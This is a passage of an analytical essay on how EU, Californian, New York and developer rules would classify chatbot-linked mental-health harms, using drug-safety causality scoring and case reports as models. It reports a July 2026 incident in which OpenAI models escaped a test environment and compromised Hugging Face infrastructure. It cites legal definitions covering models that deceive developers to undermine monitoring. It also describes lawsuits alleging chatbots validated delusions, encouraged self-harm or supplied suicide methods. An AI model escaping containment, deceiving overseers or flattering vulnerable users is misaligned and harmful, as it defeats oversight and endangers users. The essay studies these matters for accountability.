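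This seems to cover a chatbot that abruptly turns cold, but the guidance does not specify whose expectations matter. It describes a malfunction as a function "not performing as intended" or failing to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation, and an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. If the company meant to make the chatbot more formal, the change was unexpected only for the user. If only the company's expectations matter, a deliberate change can never be a malfunction, whatever its effect on people. If users' expectations are enough, almost any unannounced update could be one. A company would be easier to hold to account if its documentation had promised a stable personality.

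European law on medical devices avoids part of this difficulty. Its definition of an incident, which the Commission quotes for comparison, includes "any undesirable side-effect" and mistakes by users that result from a device's ergonomic features. A device can have a side-effect even when it works as its maker intended. The Commission notes that definitions from other laws do not apply to the AI Act. If the companion were a medical device, however, its maker would report harm to health under the medical-device rules and would have to report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73.

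#### Causation and psychological harm

Under the draft guidance, a malfunction counts as a cause of harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, which lawyers call a *but-for* test. A confusingly worded parenthesis adds that it is also enough if the harm was reasonably likely, or more likely than not, to have been avoided without the malfunction.

These two standards can give very different results. "More probable than not" means a probability above 50%, while a 30% chance is arguably a reasonable likelihood. Suppose a company receives twenty similar reports of serious illness and judges that each has a 30% chance of being due to its chatbot. On average, the chatbot would have caused six of the illnesses. The 50% threshold would exclude all twenty reports, while the looser one would admit them all, including an average of fourteen false alarms.

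Causation can also be indirect. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The guidance excludes harm due to "wrong, unexpected use" and unexpected errors by users, but it includes harm from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. Talking to an AI companion every evening is an intended use. A company might object to someone using it in place of a therapist, but would struggle to claim that this use was unforeseeable.

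In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the draft for assuming that one system fails on one occasion and causes one incident. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other until prices rose without any agreement between sellers. Their examples involve several systems, but their objection to assuming a single occasion applies equally to a person who changes over hundreds of evenings with one chatbot. The OECD's phrase "series of events" covers such a history, but the Act's definition has no equivalent.

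The draft is fairly clear about psychological harm. Serious harm to health can include a condition that requires hospital treatment or a "serious psychological disease", meaning one that impairs significant activities in a person's life, including everyday functioning. The man with the physics theory would qualify on either ground. The woman probably would not, because she has no diagnosis and still goes to work.

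The Commission says that focusing on serious incidents keeps authorities from receiving information that requires no action from them, and an authority with a small staff does need such a filter. But the filter works against the first purpose the Commission gives for reporting, which is early warning of harmful patterns, because a harmful pattern may appear first in many mild cases.

#### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

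Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so these details don't matter yet for most chatbot users. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as safety components in transport, exam scoring, software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and emotion recognition. A companion chatbot does not obviously belong among them, although one that detected emotions from a user's face or voice might. The Act separately bans harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but breaking a ban does not make an ordinary chatbot high-risk.

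Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, a package of EU amendments called the Omnibus took effect. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even if the date in Article 73 has not changed, a duty to report on high-risk systems can have little effect before the rules for those systems apply. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not seem to have published it.

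### General-purpose models

A chatbot that is not high-risk may still run on a model that the Act regulates. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them without undue delay. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

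However, the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. For models, the details come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the Code's serious incidents include severe harm to mental as well as physical health. Companies must file a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on severity, and follow up until the incident is resolved. They also commit to collecting relevant information throughout a model's life and taking corrective action, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Collecting information throughout would help with unexplained reports, since a company that starts keeping records only after someone falls ill may have lost the relevant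 conversations.

The Code is therefore a more promising route than Article 73 for reports about chatbots. It still requires severe harm, and the woman's six weeks of distress may not qualify. If the company that sells the companion uses another company's model, she writes to the seller, but the duty under Article 55 falls on the model's provider, which may never see her letter.

The best-known report to the AI Office concerned a security breach in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, note that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, and warn that future incidents may not be reportable. In that case a company could identify the victim and trace the damage through computer logs, but a sister's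 letter about her brother's illness provides no log of the damage and no clear way to separate the system's effects from everything else in his life.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report *critical safety incidents*. Sidhu and colleagues quote four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
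- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Developers have 15 days to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority.

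New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition. The definition in an earlier version required death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage.

California's definition differs from the EU's in the kinds of events it covers, as well as in how severe they must be. A model that deceives its developer can produce a reportable incident without hurting anyone. But a user's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would almost certainly not be reportable as a critical safety incident, even if everyone agreed that the chatbot had contributed. Nobody would have stolen the weights, the developer could still modify or shut down the model, and one death is far short of what the law counts as a catastrophe. The law is meant to give warning of disasters, so a lack of reports from a developer doesn't show that its product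 is harmless to individual users.

### What developers' own frameworks track

The largest developers have also published frameworks for the most serious risks, partly to meet these laws. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains which capabilities the company measures before each major release. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable.

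"Measurable" here means that OpenAI can construct or adopt tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for severe harm. A careful clinical study showing that a chatbot made people ill would not meet this criterion unless somebody also found a capability test that predicted the illness.

The criterion is practical because OpenAI withholds a model that reaches a given threshold until the safeguards are good enough, and it cannot apply that rule to a threshold nobody can measure. The framework lists risks that are not ready for such treatment as "Research Categories". The five entries include autonomous replication and nuclear threats, but none covers users' mental health.

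The woman's complaint would fail even without the measurability criterion, because OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm could meet that definition if it were counted across all of a product's users. If a chatbot with 500 million users made one in every 100,000 of them gravely ill, 5,000 people would be affected, which is severe harm on a literal reading. The risk would still have to meet the remaining criteria, and it might fail on measurability. It might also fail the requirement that the harm be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy, since illness of this kind develops slowly and the company could withdraw the product.

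In the 2025 version, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the tracked risks, saying it did not fit the criteria. The company said it would continue to study its models' persuasive and relational capabilities outside the framework, including effects on emotional well-being.

These criteria still appear to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced changes to the framework, but those it described concerned the monitoring, alignment and security of very capable models. The company was still applying the framework's thresholds in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes further reviews at each stage of development, which were prompted largely by the break-in at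 Hugging Face. None of these announcements suggests a move towards tracking users' distress.

#### Manipulation, and complaints that reach the company

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for its legal obligations in California and the EU. This one does include "harmful manipulation", presumably because of the EU's requirements. OpenAI calls its approach to the risk exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. The framework can therefore include a risk that has no settled method of measurement.

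The distress that users report still fits the framework poorly. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behavior", with examples such as election interference. A chatbot that became less friendly after an update was not strategically distorting anyone's behaviour. The framework's definition of systemic risk also gives a numerical example of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses "arising from a single incident". Five thousand separate illnesses would not fit that example unless the product's release counted as the single incident.

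OpenAI's internal plan for responding to incidents would be more useful to the woman. The company lists support tickets, reporting forms and other user feedback among the ways it may discover a possible AI safety incident. Staff then assess whether the event qualifies and how severe it is. If the companion were an OpenAI product, her letter could start this process without any proof of cause. But the framework describes the plan's definitions only as broad and "optimized for operational decision-making", so an outsider can't predict the result or check whether staff applied the definitions consistently.

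OpenAI covers ordinary behaviour in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should act. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 revision includes harm minimisation, human agency and care among five core values. OpenAI admits that its current models do not fully reflect the document. A regulator could still use it to judge whether a model performed "as intended".

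Other developers make similar distinctions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns catastrophic risks, and the company runs its tests on suicide and self-harm as part of its ordinary safety work. Google DeepMind has added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, according to a blog post by Winsome Marketing. Such a level describes how powerful a model's manipulative abilities are, so it would not cover distress that arose without manipulation.

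### One report under every rule

The table shows how each rule applies to the woman's report, with no diagnosis, faulty transcript or changed score to support it. Where her report would go to a developer, the table assumes that OpenAI made the chatbot.

| Rule | Link to the system that the rule requires | Harm that the rule covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An allegation that implicates the system | Harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Admits it as an allegation |
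| AIAAIC Repository | The event causes harm or might cause it | Disruption, loss, emergency or crisis in a sudden, public event | Doubtful, because the distress was gradual and is not public |
| OECD definition | Development, use or malfunction leads to the harm, directly or indirectly | Includes any harm to health | Doubtful, because nobody has established the cause and distress may not count as harm to health |
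| CSET harm framework | Not the basis for separating tangible from intangible harm | Both tangible and intangible harm | Probably classifies it as intangible |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link or its reasonable likelihood; suspicion after a death | Death, serious harm to health and other serious outcomes | Excludes it, because the chatbot is probably not high-risk and the harm is probably not serious |
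| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Article 55 itself sets no standard of proof | Includes severe harm to mental health | Probably excludes it, because the harm is not severe enough |
| SB 53 and RAISE | One of four listed events | Death, bodily injury or catastrophe; none needed for some deception | Excludes it, because none of the listed events occurred |
| Preparedness Framework | A plausible causal pathway and a measurable capability | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Excludes it, mainly because of the scale of the harm |
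| OpenAI's incident response plan | None before staff assess the report | The company's own operational definitions | Can consider it, but the outcome is unpredictable |

The lack of a proven cause has little effect on whether the woman's report counts. Proof that the update caused her distress would make the OECD definition much easier to satisfy, but the EU, California and New York rules would still exclude her report because of the type of system, the severity of the harm or the kind of event.

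Once the harm is severe enough, whether a report counts can depend on what caused the harm. Suppose that after six weeks the woman develops severe depression and can no longer work. Her illness could now count as severe harm to mental health under the Code of Practice, and if the chatbot were a high-risk system, its provider would have to decide whether a causal link was reasonably likely. The transcripts and scores would be the same as before. California's and New York's laws would still exclude the report, and so would the Preparedness Framework.

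## Judging whether an AI system caused one person's harm

Some of these rules depend on a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, but give an assessor little help in judging a single case. Drug regulators have had the same problem for decades. When a patient falls ill after taking a medicine and nobody knows how the medicine could have caused the illness, somebody still has to decide whether to treat the medicine as a suspected cause.

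### When a drug becomes a suspect

Drug safety distinguishes an *adverse event*, which is anything medically bad that happens to a person taking a drug, from an *adverse reaction*, which the drug caused. The American rules for drug trials, in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, define an intermediate category, the *suspected adverse reaction*, as an event with a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it, meaning there is "evidence to suggest a causal relationship". A company must report such a reaction within 15 days of establishing that it is serious and unexpected.

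A drug company can link a medical event to a drug without knowing the mechanism. A single case is enough if the event is rare and has a known, strong association with drugs, as some severe skin reactions do. One or more cases can also be enough if the event, such as a torn tendon, isn't commonly caused by drugs but is otherwise rare among the people taking this drug. If patients often suffer the event anyway, the company needs a comparison showing that it happens more often with the drug than without it.

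A first psychotic episode might be treated like a torn tendon in a trial, while the bad sleep and low mood of the woman with the companion chatbot would need a comparison. But a trial has hundreds or thousands of participants, while a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom will have a first psychotic episode in any given week by coincidence.

The American standard used to be looser. In 1997 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called for reports whenever a causal relationship "cannot be ruled out", according to *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials*. It adopted the present wording in 2010. According to PhRMA Japan, an industry group, the FDA had reviewed its past reports and concluded that the old standard only added noise. An assessor can hardly ever rule out that a chatbot contributed to a heavy user's distress, so the old standard would admit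 nearly every report of it.

Once a drug is on the market, however, a report from the public needs no separate evidence of cause. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in March 2026, treats an unprompted report from a patient, friend or relative as a suspected reaction even if the reporter says nothing about the cause. The report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an event. The sister's letter would have met these requirements when it arrived if chatbots were medicines.

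### Categories and points

After accepting a report, an assessor may grade the strength of the causal link. One widely used system comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. WHO-UMC lists six categories:

| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no disease or other drug can explain the event; plausible response to stopping; a specific, recognised medical event; return on resuming, if necessary |
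| Probable | Reasonable timing; another explanation is unlikely; reasonable response to stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing; disease or another drug could also explain the event; information on stopping may be missing |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable; other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data or is still examining them |
| Unassessable | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it |

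Most reports of drug reactions end up as "possible" or "probable", so the assessor starts with one of these and moves up or down until the criteria fit. An event that many things can cause never qualifies as "certain", even if it returns when the patient takes the drug again. Under this rule, a delusion would never qualify as "certain". A man may believe that his chatbot has chosen him for a mission, but this only shows where the delusion got its content and doesn't establish that the chatbot caused it. People had delusions about radio and television before there were chatbots.

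WHO-UMC acknowledges that grading reduces disagreement between assessors but can't prove the connection between a drug and a harm or measure how much the drug contributed.

Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, tried to leave less to the assessor's judgement. They had two physicians and four pharmacists classify 63 published cases using the conventional definitions of "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful". Any two of them agreed on only 41% to 57% of the cases. Six weeks later the same assessors scored the cases using ten weighted questions, and agreement rose to between 83% and 92%.

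Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that their observers could agree and all be wrong, since no independent standard existed to check them against. Reviewers in other studies have not always agreed as closely. LiverTox, an American government reference work on liver damage from drugs, cites a study in which two reviewers applied the questionnaire to 225 suspected cases and agreed on 45% of them. In Naranjo's original study, the question about alternative causes produced the most disagreement.

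### Scoring the man with the physics theory

Suppose he has never had a psychiatric illness, though an uncle has bipolar disorder. His sister says he was sleeping normally when he began talking to the chatbot, and that he got worse as he spent more hours on it. In hospital he has no phone, takes antipsychotic medication and recovers in three weeks. A month after going home, while still taking his tablets, he opens the chatbot again. Within ten days the old belief is back, and he returns to hospital.

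The table uses the weights and instructions in LiverTox, with "chatbot" in place of "drug". "Do not know" always scores 0 and also covers questions that don't apply.

| Question | Yes | No | His score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Published accounts exist, but their conclusions about cause are disputed |
| 2. Did the event appear after use began? | +2 | −1 | +2 | His sister says he was well at the start |
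| 3. Did it improve when use stopped? | +1 | 0 | 0 | The medication may explain the recovery |
| 4. Did it return when use resumed? | +2 | −1 | +2 | He relapsed within ten days |
| 5. Could another cause have produced it alone? | −1 | +2 | −1 | Bipolar disorder may have begun independently |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | Nobody tried one |
| 7. Was there a toxic concentration in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Does not apply |
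| 8. Was it worse with a higher dose, or milder with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | +1 | He got worse as his use increased |
| 9. Did the person react similarly to an earlier exposure? | +1 | 0 | 0 | He had not used a chatbot like this before |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | The hospital recorded his condition |
| **Total** | | | **5** | **Probable** |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Before the relapse, the man would have scored 3. If he had gone back to the chatbot for months without trouble, he would have scored 2.

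The questions about the course of events, which cover timing, stopping, resuming and dose, offer 6 of the maximum 13 points. Questions 7 and 10, which call for a measurement or an outside observer, offer 2. The man gets 5 points from the course of events and one from his hospital notes, but loses one because he may have had an independent illness. His total of 5 is on the boundary, so without the notes he would drop to 4 and into the "possible" category. The notes confirm that he was ill, which nobody doubted, but do not show what made him ill.

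None of the ten questions is about whether a laboratory has found a fault in the drug. So if a developer told the sister that the model had passed its tests, the score would not change.

Question 5 can move the total by three points. According to LiverTox, a risk factor is not an alternative cause, so the uncle's diagnosis alone should not lower the man's score. But a first episode of bipolar disorder that happened to begin that month would be an alternative cause, and it could look exactly the same. An assessor who considered the question open would give 0, for a total of 6, while one who was satisfied that the doctors had excluded every other cause would give +2, for a total of 8.

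The scale is also inconsistent here. Its description of "probable" requires that the patient's known clinical state could not reasonably explain the event, but the man's case scores as "probable" even after losing a point because such an explanation exists. An assessor using the WHO-UMC criteria would more naturally choose "possible". The total is a way of ranking cases, so a score of 5 out of 13 does not mean there is a 38% chance that the chatbot was responsible.

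The woman's case needs an adjustment because she suspects that *losing* the old chatbot harmed her. For withdrawal reactions, Naranjo and colleagues replace stopping the drug with giving it again. Her distress followed the update, which scores 2 points. If the company restored the old version and she recovered, her total would rise to 3. Nobody has investigated other causes, so that question scores 0. Her report rates as "possible", even though she has no diagnosis, faulty transcript or changed benchmark score.

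### Where a chatbot is not like a drug

A drug's dose can be measured because each tablet contains a known quantity of one substance. Hours of use are a poor measure of exposure to a chatbot, because an hour spent planning meals would count the same as an hour spent being told that one has overturned modern physics. An assessor would have to count the conversations on the relevant subject, and perhaps measure how strongly the replies agreed with the user.

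The AI system may also change between uses. Question 4 assumes that the patient resumes the same drug at a similar dose. If the developer updated the model while the man was in hospital, he returned to a different product, possibly without knowing it. A relapse would then be weaker evidence against the old version. If he had stayed well, the case would have lost a point even though he had not used the old version again.

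Memory makes the effects of both stopping and resuming harder to interpret. Some chatbots keep information from past conversations, so his first message after a month away could reach a system that has already stored his theory. An engineer who typed the same message from a new account would not reproduce that exposure. A person who stops using a chatbot also keeps his beliefs and perhaps his saved transcripts, so a failure to improve is only weak evidence that the chatbot did not cause the harm. The questionnaire's scoring suits this case because it does not subtract a point when the person fails to improve.

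The most serious difficulty is that symptoms can increase chatbot use. People in a manic episode often sleep little and talk a great deal, and a chatbot is available at night when other people are asleep. Perhaps the man had a few short nights that his sister didn't notice, and the illness was already giving him the energy for those long conversations. Perhaps he reopened the chatbot after his discharge because he was falling ill again. If so, the illness would have caused the timing, the relapse and the apparent effect of dose, which together provide all 5 of his points from the course of events.

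Assessing a chatbot is easier than assessing a medicine in one respect, because a chat log can hold every message with its time, while a medicine leaves no such record of what it did in the body. The assessor can compare the log with the user's phone records or messages to his sister to see whether the bad nights came before or after the long sessions. If the chatbot advised him to stop taking a medicine and he wrote an hour later that he had thrown it away, the log would also be strong evidence for one step in the causal chain. The questionnaire has no question that would count this evidence.

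### A proposed feedback loop

A person's illness and a chatbot may both help explain the same harm. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each can strengthen the other. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

In their account, people rate a model's answers during training and tend to like answers that support what they already believe, so the model learns to supply them. The user has biases too, and people with psychosis are especially liable to form confident beliefs on little evidence. When he mentions a suspicion, the chatbot endorses it fluently and confidently, and he takes this for independent confirmation. He writes his next message with more conviction, and because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, its next reply is more emphatic too. If he also sees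 less of his friends, he loses the people most likely to disagree with him.

A little invented arithmetic shows why such a loop could harm one user and leave another alone. Suppose that each unit of added conviction in the user produces *a* units of added agreement from the chatbot, and each unit of added agreement produces *b* units of further conviction. As long as *ab* is less than 1, an initial rise of one unit eventually grows to

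1 / (1 − *ab*).

When the chatbot's agreeableness *a* is 0.9, a sceptical user with a suggestibility *b* of 0.2 reaches about 1.2 units, and a suggestible one with *b* = 0.9 reaches about 5.3. If the developer reduces *a* to 0.5, the suggestible user reaches only about 1.8. The user's vulnerability and the chatbot's agreeableness multiply each other, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the result was caused by each. Question 5 of the questionnaire is poorly suited to such a case because it concerns causes that could have produced the harm *on their own*.

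The evidence for the account is thin. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. The simulated users had varying degrees of paranoia and talked about a worrying event at work. The chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Paranoia in either the simulated user or the chatbot increased paranoia in the other.

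That is what the account predicts, but the experiment involved no people. The researchers also assigned the chatbot's persona at the start, assuming that long use might plausibly produce something like it. The simulation therefore doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot would develop a paranoid persona over five weeks. Two of the researchers report similar dynamics in their own patients with emerging psychosis and mania. These reports make the idea more credible but don't separate cause from coincidence. The researchers call many aspects of the proposal speculative and don't know how common the loop is. Experiments with human participants can test parts of the proposal.

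### Raine v. OpenAI

Courts have to decide these cases before there is a settled theory. Adam Raine, from California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

The fact-checking site PolitiFact describes the family's case using court records and parts of the transcripts. Adam came to confide in ChatGPT, which told him that it had seen his darkest thoughts and was still his friend. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, the chatbot advised him not to. The lawsuit also alleges that it gave him information about methods. The family claims that ChatGPT contributed both by helping with the plan and by keeping him from people who might have prevented it.

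OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the lawsuit, summarised in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company says Adam told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it, that a higher dose of a medication had made his depression worse, and that people he trusted ignored his cries for help. OpenAI adds that he broke its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. According to PolitiFact, it also told the court that the chatbot had referred him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. In a public statement, the company complained that the lawsuit quoted his chats selectively.

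The early suicidal thoughts are good evidence that ChatGPT did not create his vulnerability, but much weaker evidence that it played no part in his death that April. A drug assessor, likewise, does not treat a risk factor as an alternative cause. The change in medication is a rival explanation, although it too could have combined with the conversations to cause his death. The referrals show that the chatbot often responded as its makers intended, but a few terrible replies could still have contributed to his death.

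The point about terms of use concerns responsibility more than cause. If Adam's misuse of ChatGPT contributed to his death, then using ChatGPT contributed to it. OpenAI avoids conceding this by making its argument conditional. In its filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI argues that "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", misuse contributed "directly and proximately". In law, a proximate cause is one connected closely enough to the harm to justify holding somebody responsible, so it matters to OpenAI whether the use was foreseeable. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act.

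Both sides rely on the transcripts, but the full set is under seal. Outsiders have the family's excerpts and the company's description of the rest.

### Other cases, and their position in December 2026

The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died in April 2026 at 15, say that he had no history of mental illness. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy to nihilism over three months. They also say that a police investigation named prolonged philosophical discussion with an AI as a contributing factor. If he had no history of mental illness, OpenAI will find it harder to attribute his death to earlier illness, although he may still have been in distress that nobody knew about.

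*Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a case at the other extreme. A man who already had bipolar disorder alleges in a lawsuit that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour. He needs to show only that it made this episode worse, not that it gave him the disorder.

The same conversations with a chatbot can raise separate questions of cause. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates sued OpenAI, hers in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI argued that the federal case should not proceed alongside the state case, but a federal judge let it continue on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused her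 death may be a different question from whether it did so in a way that caused his, but he did not decide either question.

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide at 29 after months of confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist". Neither her family nor her human therapist knew that she was suicidal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* reports that the chatbot advised her to seek professional help and gave her the number of a crisis line. Her parents chose not to sue, but her mother claims that without the chatbot, Sophie would have told more to people who could help, and "might be alive today". Reading the chatbot's replies could not settle this claim, because each reply could be harmless even if together they took the place of a conversation with her father, who is a psychologist.

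The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three new ones, including the Habib case. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December, the Habib case was one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

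### What an evaluator needs instead

In an American civil trial, a family claiming that a chatbot contributed to a harm normally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence supports only a one-in-four chance, the family should lose. An evaluator with the same evidence has good reason to keep investigating, because she has to consider future users and can revise her conclusion as she learns more.

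A verdict would also be hard to use as data. A company can win because the law doesn't hold it responsible for a particular kind of use, even if the jury thinks its chatbot contributed. A settlement can end a case without any finding. Adam Raine used GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024. A judgement about that model would reveal little about its successors unless somebody checked whether they give the same kinds of reply.

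To judge whether an AI system caused one person's harm, an evaluator needs the full transcript, the model version, the memory settings and a dated account of the person's symptoms, but doesn't need to know who was to blame. Litigation can force a company to produce these records and then keep them from everyone else. It also discourages the company from recording that a complaint looks plausible, since a plaintiff's lawyer may later read the note. American drug law addresses part of this problem. Under the reporting rules in the eCFR, a safety report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the event, and the company that files it can still deny that it did.

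## What many reports together can show

More detail about the man with the physics theory might not settle whether the chatbot contributed to his illness. When drug regulators can't settle a question like this from one case, they look for similar cases, because many of them together can be hard to explain by chance. How many they need depends on how many people would have fallen ill anyway and on who reports.

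### The 185 reports to the Human Line Project

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, published in September 2026 by researchers at King's College London and the Human Line Project, a support group, is an early attempt to pool such cases. The researchers started with 237 responses to the group's web form and removed duplicates, empty responses and accounts with too little detail. That left 95 accounts from users and 90 second-hand accounts, mostly from relatives and partners. Raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, and 50 of those 102 described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. About a fifth of all the accounts mentioned admission to hospital, and four of the second-hand accounts described a suicide.

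It is hard to tell from a short account whether somebody was deluded. The paired raters agreed about this in 70.8% of the reports, but they would have agreed on some of them by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here was 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement and that the raters achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond that. Another rater settled the disagreements, so the figure of 102 depends partly on one person's judgement. Kappa was only 0.35 on whether the account described a first mental illness, which is the item most needed to support a claim that chatbots make healthy people ill.

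Users and their relatives gave rather different accounts:

| Feature of the account | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 32% | 59% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 38% | 26% |
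| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

The researchers suggest that people in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, and that relatives may write mainly about the most noticeable cases. The form probably contributed too, because it had direct questions for relatives about whether the person had become isolated and had called the AI conscious, but none about earlier diagnoses. The study's overall figure of 32% for previous mental illness is therefore almost certainly too low. More than half of the users writing for themselves mentioned a diagnosis. The gap in the last two rows may simply be because users had read the conversations and relatives often had not.

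In most reports that gave a date, the trouble began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update and a feature that let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. The researchers mention both but add that the cluster may only reflect growing use. The cluster could also be a result of when the support group opened its form, which was August 2025. A family whose trouble had started in June would have been looking for help then, but one whose trouble had started two years earlier might have stopped looking.

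The researchers call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and do not claim to show how common the harms are or whether chatbots cause them. For that, they would need data on people who did not write in, including some who had never used a chatbot. But severe accounts with recurring features are reason enough for psychiatrists to ask patients about chatbots and for developers to test long conversations.

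### How many users would fall ill anyway

The study puts ChatGPT's audience at 900 million people a week. According to Observer, a news site, studies estimate that between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year. If ChatGPT had no effect on anybody's mind, the number of its users who developed psychosis in a year would still be somewhere between

900,000,000 × 15 / 100,000 = 135,000

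and

900,000,000 × 100 / 100,000 = 900,000.

That is at least 2,600 people a week. Some of them will have been talking to ChatGPT about the ideas that became their delusions, since people who are falling ill talk about what preoccupies them. Radio and television have also featured in delusions, but *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes chatbots as new in that they answer fluently and can seem personal.

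If one in a thousand of these coincidental cases led somebody to blame the chatbot and find the support group's form, the group would receive between 68 and 450 such reports in six months. It received 102 reports involving delusions in about six months, so the number of reports is no evidence of an effect.

The calculation isn't evidence against an effect either. If ChatGPT doubled a true baseline of 135,000 psychosis cases a year, the increase could go unnoticed in worldwide totals, because the top of the estimated range is nearly seven times the bottom. The calculation also assumes that ChatGPT's users resemble the populations in the studies, but they may well be at higher risk, because young adults take up chatbots eagerly and are at the age when psychosis most often begins.

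### Comparisons that could show an excess

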